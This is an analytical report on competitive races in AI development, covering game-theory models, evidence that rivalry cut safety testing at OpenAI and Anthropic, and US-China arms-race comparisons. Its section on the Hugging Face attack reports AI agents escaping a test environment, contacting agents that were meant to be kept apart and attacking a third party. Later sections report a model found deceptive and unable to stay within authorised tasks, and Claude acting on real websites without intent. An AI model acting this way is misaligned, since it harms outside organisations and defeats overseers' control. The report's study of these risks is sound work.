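A company's speed can be anything from 0 to 1, and safety improves at a constant speed *g* somewhere in between. There is danger only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. Each company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. If both keep pace with safety instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps advancing.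 What happens depends on how those two amounts compare with the effective hazard, a single rate that stands for the danger of racing:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing can't last, and both companies earn more by racing.
- Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing can persist.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can persist but endless racing can't, since a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

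If *α* is 30% a year, *β* is 20% and *g* is 0.5, and the danger is the same however far capability gets ahead of safety, the cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year. At a danger of 8%, the companies are in a stag hunt. If safety research sped up so that *g* was 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%, and only pacing would be stable at a danger of 8%. Better safety research makes developers race harder in Gan's model, but here it helps to end the race because companies can keep pace with safety without going much slower.

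The lowest range is the most worrying for the public. Companies there prefer the race and aren't trapped in it, since a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about society's losses. Slowing them down would take an outside rule or liability for the harm.

In the middle range, companies can hold each other to a slow pace by threatening to race if either one speeds up. The threat works less well when new capabilities stay hidden inside a company until release. A company that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *L* is the delay before its rival finds out. With a discount rate of 12% a year added to the example above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing survives a delay of up to 4.3 years when the danger is 8% a year, but only 17 months when it is 6%, and no delay when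 it is 5%. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long capabilities stay hidden.

They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company, could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress. One candidate is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Even without the power to forbid anything, such an evaluator might slow the race by letting rivals know where each of them stands. But it would have to pass that information on, and even then restraint would be possible but not guaranteed, because racing is also a stable outcome unless the danger is high.

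*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows how seeing more can even make matters worse. It begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the paper's model, two companies advance until they stop, and stopping is final. The danger comes only from building stronger systems, not from using existing ones, so in Gan's terms it is entirely step hazard.

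Suppose the danger of going further eventually outweighs the profit. The race then ends at a definite point if each company knows the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops. If the companies are slow to learn of a stop, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which makes an eventual disaster certain. The same happens, however quickly they detect a stop, if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

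When companies trust each other moderately, they could either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection of a rival's stop can at first rule out the immediate stop. Each company would rather stop second, and if it expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by continuing until it has confirmation. Neither stops if both reason this way. An immediate stop becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough that a company can count on its rival to follow almost immediately.

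## What rivalry has done to safety work inside AI companies

The models above assume that rivalry makes developers less careful. Even without rivals, real companies can neglect safety because they are growing too fast, need revenue or have executives who think the danger is small. Rivalry may therefore contribute little to a safety lapse that happens during a race.

This section grades the evidence that competition caused a decision about safety work. The evidence is strong if the decision-makers gave their rivals as a reason. It is moderate if they, or staff close to the work, described a pressure that rivalry could well have produced, such as a launch date. It is weak if only the timing or an outsider's opinion suggests rivalry.

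### Shorter tests and late documents

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. The model launched on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes got only days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

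People familiar with the tests told the Financial Times that competition had shortened them. This is moderate evidence, because the sources were close to the work but were anonymous and didn't set the dates. OpenAI said it had become more efficient. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though people still did some testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its frontier safety framework, every new frontier model goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, follows only if an internal safety group asks for it. Testing can therefore cover as much as before in fewer days. But OpenAI also says in the framework that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a shorter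 round may leave more for users to discover.

Companies also released some models before publishing their safety documents. OpenAI released its deep research agent at the start of February 2025 and the system card about three weeks later, and Google was similarly late with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. These cases are weak evidence about competition, because a late report may mean that a company skipped tests or only that nobody had finished writing it.

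### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a condition it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reports that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

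The provision makes some sense. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on another protect few people and annoy many honest users. But each company judges only the risk it adds itself. Suppose an unprotected model creates a 2% chance a year of a severe attack, and five other companies loosen their safeguards, each adding 0.4 percentage points. Together they would double the risk, even though each could call its own share too small to matter.

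Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without a formal change. When the safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the duty to make an announcement doesn't clearly cover that judgement. The framework is strong evidence that rivalry has shaped OpenAI's rules, since OpenAI names other developers as the reason for the exception, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of them.

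Anthropic went further in February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain, its earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. It cites a collective action problem: if a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before any rival had forced it to, saying that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

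The company gave journalists similar reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Of the cases in the record, this one has the strongest evidence that competition was a cause.

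Competitive pressure was not the only cause, though. Anthropic also said that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. A company without rivals would have had the same problem. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that blaming competitive pressure alone oversimplifies the change but doesn't seem wrong, and notes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

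In place of the pause, Anthropic made promises about its most capable models that depend on what its rivals are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every close rival can make such an argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
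| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay |

These commitments are conditional, which suits a stag hunt. They leave a gap in the last row, where a race is most dangerous. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Earlier changes to the same policy show that a company can loosen a rule for reasons other than competition. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, because it had found that three months left teams too little time for thorough work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop, saying that these insiders did not significantly affect the risk. Both changes made the policy easier to meet, but Anthropic gave technical reasons for them, so they are weak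 evidence of competitive pressure.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

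The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They studied the agents' behaviour rather than the company's management, so their findings provide little evidence about whether competition played a part. A New York Times report that September is more useful. According to Business Standard's version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. OpenAI has also admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*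 (2026).

This is moderate evidence, because the executives gave the launch date as their reason, and a launch date can come from a revenue target as easily as from a rival. The explicit claim about rivals comes from an outsider, Joshua Saxe of the company Abundant Security. He thinks OpenAI has cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has slowed some of its AI development, but needs to improve faster.

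Other facts suggest causes besides rivalry. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about security practices even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, when the commercial race had hardly begun. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists British government researchers, who have no product to launch, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among those who disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' networks. Part of the problem is probably that testers everywhere underestimated what the models could do.

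### Leaders and culture

OpenAI's critics often blame its leadership for the company's safety problems. A New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, accuses Sam Altman, the chief executive, of repeatedly neglecting safety commitments he had championed in public. It draws on memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs a competitor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explained the loss of safety researchers by telling the magazine that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of the traditional work on AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Fortune (2024) that he had begun to worry about the company's culture before November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon took him back. Three directors who focused on safety then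 lost their seats, which convinced Kokotajlo that his worries were justified.

More complaints followed the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticised the company's culture in an essay and called for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Both disputes are weak evidence about competition, because a company can treat its critics badly for many reasons.

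The effects of leadership and rivalry are hard to separate at a single company, but comparing two companies helps. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, yet in the same race they dropped at least one important commitment, their promise to pause. Altman's outlook therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### When companies slowed down

Both companies have also slowed down for safety. By late August 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its work on new models. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,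 and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic paused some AI training around the end of August, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

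The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. OpenAI had planned a release, found a specific fault and accepted a visible delay while its rivals kept working. It may have had commercial reasons too, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Delaying the share sale was probably less of a sacrifice than it looked, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic's loss of internet access may make its tests less realistic but needn't delay a product.

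All these decisions came after the Hugging Face attack, when lawmakers from both American parties were calling for more scrutiny. OpenAI's main rivals had disclosed similar incidents, and the heads of several companies soon called for a slowdown. A company that slows down alone in a quiet year falls further behind its rivals. The decisions are therefore stronger evidence that a scandal can outweigh competition for a few months than that competition has little effect in ordinary times.

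### How the pressure reaches safety teams

Release dates put pressure on testing because most testing comes at the end of a project. If a company plans eight weeks of training and six of testing, and training overruns by four weeks, keeping the launch date leaves two weeks for tests. A company without rivals loses little by moving the date, but one that expects a competitor's launch may lose customers and attention, and its safety team then has to argue for each extra week.

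Safety research also needs staff time and computing power that a company could use to build or sell models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His complaint that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" points to commercial pressure in general more than to any particular rival. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that safety goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes its safety goals partly to make them harder to neglect.

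Investors make it harder for AI companies to be cautious. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars when their chief executives called for a slowdown, and that AI stocks fell that week. He adds that AI investment may reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown could affect many people besides the companies' shareholders. The fall in share prices shows that investors dislike an industry-wide slowdown. Slowing down alone would presumably hurt a company more, because its customers could go elsewhere, but the fall doesn't show how investors would respond to that.

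The fear of losing talent can push a company to speed up or slow down. A company that slows down may lose researchers who want to work on the strongest models, and one that hurries may lose its safety researchers, as OpenAI did in 2024. Losing safety researchers can lead to more departures, because each one leaves fewer people inside to object to the next shortcut. There is little evidence that companies have cut safety to keep their other researchers. Anthropic's worry that a paused company would lose its ability to do safety research may rest partly on the fear of losing talent.

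### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. The study took place in late 2025, before the events of 2026.

The experts expected competitive dynamics to be among the most harmful of the 24 risks if companies and governments added no new precautions. They rated the severity at 3.49 out of 5, level with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

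The experts estimated that, even with practical precautions in place, five of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was not one of the five, but every risk had at least a 5% chance. The experts seem to think that precautions would greatly reduce the harm from racing.

These numbers can't show whether rivalry erodes safety. The definition given to the experts already included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so they were judging how bad the effect would be. The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out a model that then helped someone build a weapon, the harm could count under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

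### A comparison that would isolate rivalry

A researcher who wanted to measure the effect would compare how the same developer tests its models with and without a rival about to launch. Unexpected announcements by rivals are useful here because the developer doesn't choose when they come. The researcher would check how far each round of testing fell short of the plan written before the announcement. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

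| During testing | Days planned | Days used | Days cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival announces a competing model | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| No rival announces anything | 40 | 34 | 6 |

Rivalry would account for 12 of the 18 days. Testing would lose the other 6 anyway, for example because training overruns or automated tests finish early. Newspaper reports of shortened testing give only the first row, and usually without the plan.

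The researcher would need a dated test plan for every model, a log of the tests that staff ran or dropped, and a list of the problems that remained at launch. Records of when executives learned of a rival's plans, and of the staff and computing power assigned to safety each week, would matter just as much. The number of days spent testing could mislead on its own, since a shorter test may be a better one. An independent team could therefore run the same long set of tests on every model after its release and count the serious problems that the developer had missed. If models launched under competitive pressure had more missed problems, rivalry would have harmed safety as well as the testing schedule.

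Companies keep nearly all of these records private. Embedded evaluators could collect them, but each company would have to let the evaluators combine its data with its competitors'. Even then, six developers each releasing four major models a year would provide only 24 cases annually. Most of those releases would fall close to a rival's, leaving few periods without a rival launch for comparison. A common rule that limited the pace of development but left testing to the companies would make the effect of rivalry easier to measure if it covered some developers before others. If rivalry had been cutting tests short, testing should then lengthen first at the developers whose closest rivals had to slow down too.

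## Races begun on a mistaken belief about the rival

Governments often have to guess what a rival state is building in secret, whereas AI companies can watch each other's product launches. In the twentieth century, the United States twice rushed to develop a new weapon because it had guessed wrong about a rival. Several researchers think it is now making a similar mistake about China and AI.

### How a fear seems to confirm itself

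When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals may feel less safe and arm too. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It can produce an arms race between two states that both wanted to avoid one.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has secretly started building a new weapon. The government would lose 100 if it faced that weapon without one of its own, while building one costs 20 and prevents the loss. It therefore builds, because the expected loss from not building is 30, even though it thinks the rival probably isn't building one.

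The rival sees the new factories and makes the same calculation. Suppose that, if it had no programme before, there is an 80% chance it now starts one. When the first government discovers a programme on the other side, it should raise its estimate that the rival meant to build all along only from 30% to 35%, because a frightened rival would probably have started one too. But a government can easily underrate how threatening it looks. If the first government thinks there was only a 10% chance that a harmless rival would build, its estimate rises to 81%, and an even larger build-up seems justified.

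Robert Jervis, who developed Herz's idea in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI has this problem, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is stronger, and each may think it would win a war.

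### The German bomb

Most of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out effort, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Its advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. The historian Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), dates the German army's loss of interest to a few months earlier.

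The American project cost about $2 billion and took up 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much.

Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. Their decision to continue once they knew more is harder to defend. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the bomb had other uses, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening the American position against the Soviet Union. The project, begun for fear of a German bomb, also helped the Soviet Union build one, because Soviet spies stole its secrets.

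### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American officials believed it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Politicians called this the missile gap. American intelligence estimates, since declassified, show how the expected number shrank:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 by mid-1960 at the latest, 500 by mid-1962 |
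| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number, 1961 | About 4 |

Belfield and Ruhl quote the last figure from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who was a nuclear adviser to the American government at the time. Ellsberg put the American force at about 40, so the gap was ten to one in America's favor.

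Satellite photographs, which became available in August 1960, did the most to correct the estimates. Before that, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Army and Navy had argued for lower estimates than the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles and so had the most to gain from a high estimate.

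The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles even though the gap had disappeared. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes that number largely to bargaining among the Kennedy administration, the Air Force and Congress. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and overtook the American total of 1,054 ICBMs around 1970. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush also hastened the point at which a president had only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

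Some specialists reject the missile gap as an example of the security dilemma, though it looks like a perfect one. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020), by a former Pentagon official, revives the work of the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who denied that the United States had started the arms race. Wohlstetter found in the 1970s that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers for much of the 1960s had been too low. The missile gap was therefore one large overestimate in a record that also contains underestimates. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build, especially after it had to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

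In both cases, the mistake was corrected too late to stop the race. A false belief can start a programme, but after a few years the programme has a budget, a workforce and supporters who want it for other reasons. Good information about a rival is therefore most useful before the build-up begins.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The United States was at war with Germany and had no commercial reason to build an atomic bomb, whereas AI companies sell what they build. Even if everyone learned that China had no interest in superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other for users and investors. Correcting a mistaken belief about China would therefore remove one reason to hurry, but probably not the main one.

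Belief in the missile gap ended because a satellite could photograph launch sites. Satellites can also find data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a stronger model or to answer customers' questions. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could fake progress in AI and provoke others into an expensive attempt to match it. This worry is realistic for secret military systems, but much less so for public models, which outsiders can test within hours of release.

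Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, rejects the label "arms race" for military competition in AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He points out that scholars usually reserve the term for unusually fast growth in military spending, and that AI made up less than 1% of the American defence budget. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which was still only about 0.2% of its total request. Scharre nevertheless worries that the rivalry will erode safety, because armed forces afraid of falling behind will deploy AI before they have tested it properly.

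### Who tells the story of a race with China

Talk of a race can do damage even when no race exists. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of both the rhetoric and a real race, including weaker safety and a higher risk of conflict.

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have also used the argument against regulation. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead, and OpenAI's proposals for the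 Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a threat.

The companies have an interest in the story, so it needs checking, as the Air Force's estimates did, but that doesn't make it false. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that it is mostly false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the core of the argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the companies racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) are mainly American and racing each other. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the two countries are in such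 a race yet.

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the fiction could come true. Transformer's account of a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 contains a small sign of this. The White House had just published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but a security dilemma would begin this way, with the moderates on the other side losing the argument.

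### What China is pursuing

China's published policy is mostly about using AI widely. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but doesn't commit to a particular one. Transformer also reports that the government is making no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would have to do.

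Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are running several other AI races, including one for efficiency. Planned spending is consistent with his account. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

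Chinese companies' low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, though, because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips even if they want them.

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies now come close to the best American models. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes how Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others abroad and training on the outputs of American models. They worked hard to stay near the frontier, but a company content to follow closely and sell similar products for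 less would also train on a rival's outputs.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that companies can start a race without a government. The US government had no programme to build AGI when OpenAI and Google began competing, and a few Chinese companies could enter the same contest while their government concentrates on factories. The Chinese government could also take control of what they build. Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that the leaders of Chinese AI companies can't forget its crackdown on the entrepreneur Jack Ma in 2020. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) treats the race between the superpowers as real and "barely controlled", alongside the one between companies.

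A rival's aims can also change faster than its opponent can prepare. A Chinese strategy from 2025 is a poor guide to what Beijing would do in 2028 if American AI began to look decisive in war. People who favour speed see this as a reason to build a lead now. Rendall and colleagues conclude instead that the United States should avoid provoking a race that China has not yet joined.

On present evidence, the Chinese government seems to be a fast follower, though some Chinese companies would like to lead. This would be wrong if Beijing had a large secret programme, but such a programme would need many advanced chips in a few places. An early sign that China had changed course would be chips moving from several companies to one site, or a sudden construction boom at a few sites.

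### Close behind in models, far behind in computing power

On December 3, 2026, the world's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag by finding the first closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach Kimi's score of 337, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. American companies may also have had stronger private models, so the true gap could be wider. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

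The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power supply from the cooling equipment on its roofs. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3% to 12% when only the uncertainty about Horinger is included. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

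National estimates also put the United States ahead, which matters because one pair of data centres could be misleading. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Wang estimates about seven times. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

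The gap between rivals' models can be small even when the gap in their computing power is large, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs and reads the published research can match the rival's previous models with far fewer chips than the rival needed to develop them. Serving the resulting model to millions of people still takes many chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

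If the reward goes to whoever first releases a model of a given ability, the United States and China are close, and the United States could lose its lead by pausing for a few months. If it goes to whoever can run the most AI workers and experiments, the United States is far ahead. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On these figures, an American company could slow down considerably and still keep pace with a Chinese one. This depends on export controls continuing to work and on China not pooling its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate.

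An American official who looks only at test scores will think China has nearly caught up, while a Chinese official who looks at data centres will think the United States is about to take a permanent lead and is also blocking chip sales. American officials defend those chip controls as protection, but the controls have helped make Huawei central to China's AI effort. Officials in Washington can then cite every improvement in Huawei's chips as proof that China was racing all along.

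## What a state would gain or lose by being first

A government could accept that China is only following and still decide to race if it thought the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect the winner to gain such an advantage see racing as self-defence. Critics reply that such a powerful technology would be too dangerous to build in a hurry.

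### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He expects superintelligence to give its owner billions of automated scientists, who could make a century of military progress in under ten years. Robot factories could make the economy grow by tens of percent a year and produce huge numbers of weapons.

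Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks that if China had such a lead in superintelligence, its rulers could impose their will abroad and use obedient robot police to protect themselves from revolt at home.

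The Trump administration also wants to win. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In practice, the government has been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which a state that put winning above everything else would hardly do.

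David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 that too much regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Moriarty, 2026). In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for anything in return (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin, 2026). He would rely on product liability, not government approvals, to keep companies careful. Companies can drop a voluntary slowdown more easily than Congress can repeal a law, but while the slowdown lasts, China gains ground just as fast as it would under a mandatory one.

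The case for racing depends on four premises: the lead would be decisive, it would last long enough to use, the winner would control the system, and the rival would do worse things with it. It also assumes that the rival is racing or soon will be, which is doubtful in China's case.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Aschenbrenner's figure of a century of military progress in ten years implies a decade of progress each year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the gap between the coalition and Iraq, but a three-month lead would amount to only two and a half years of progress, which would rarely decide a war between major powers.

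Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could still be decisive if AI improves itself fast enough. But for a three-month lead to equal 20 years of ordinary progress, military technology would have to advance at 80 times its normal speed. Nobody knows whether it could, and the assumption that it could is probably the biggest empirical guess in the case for racing.

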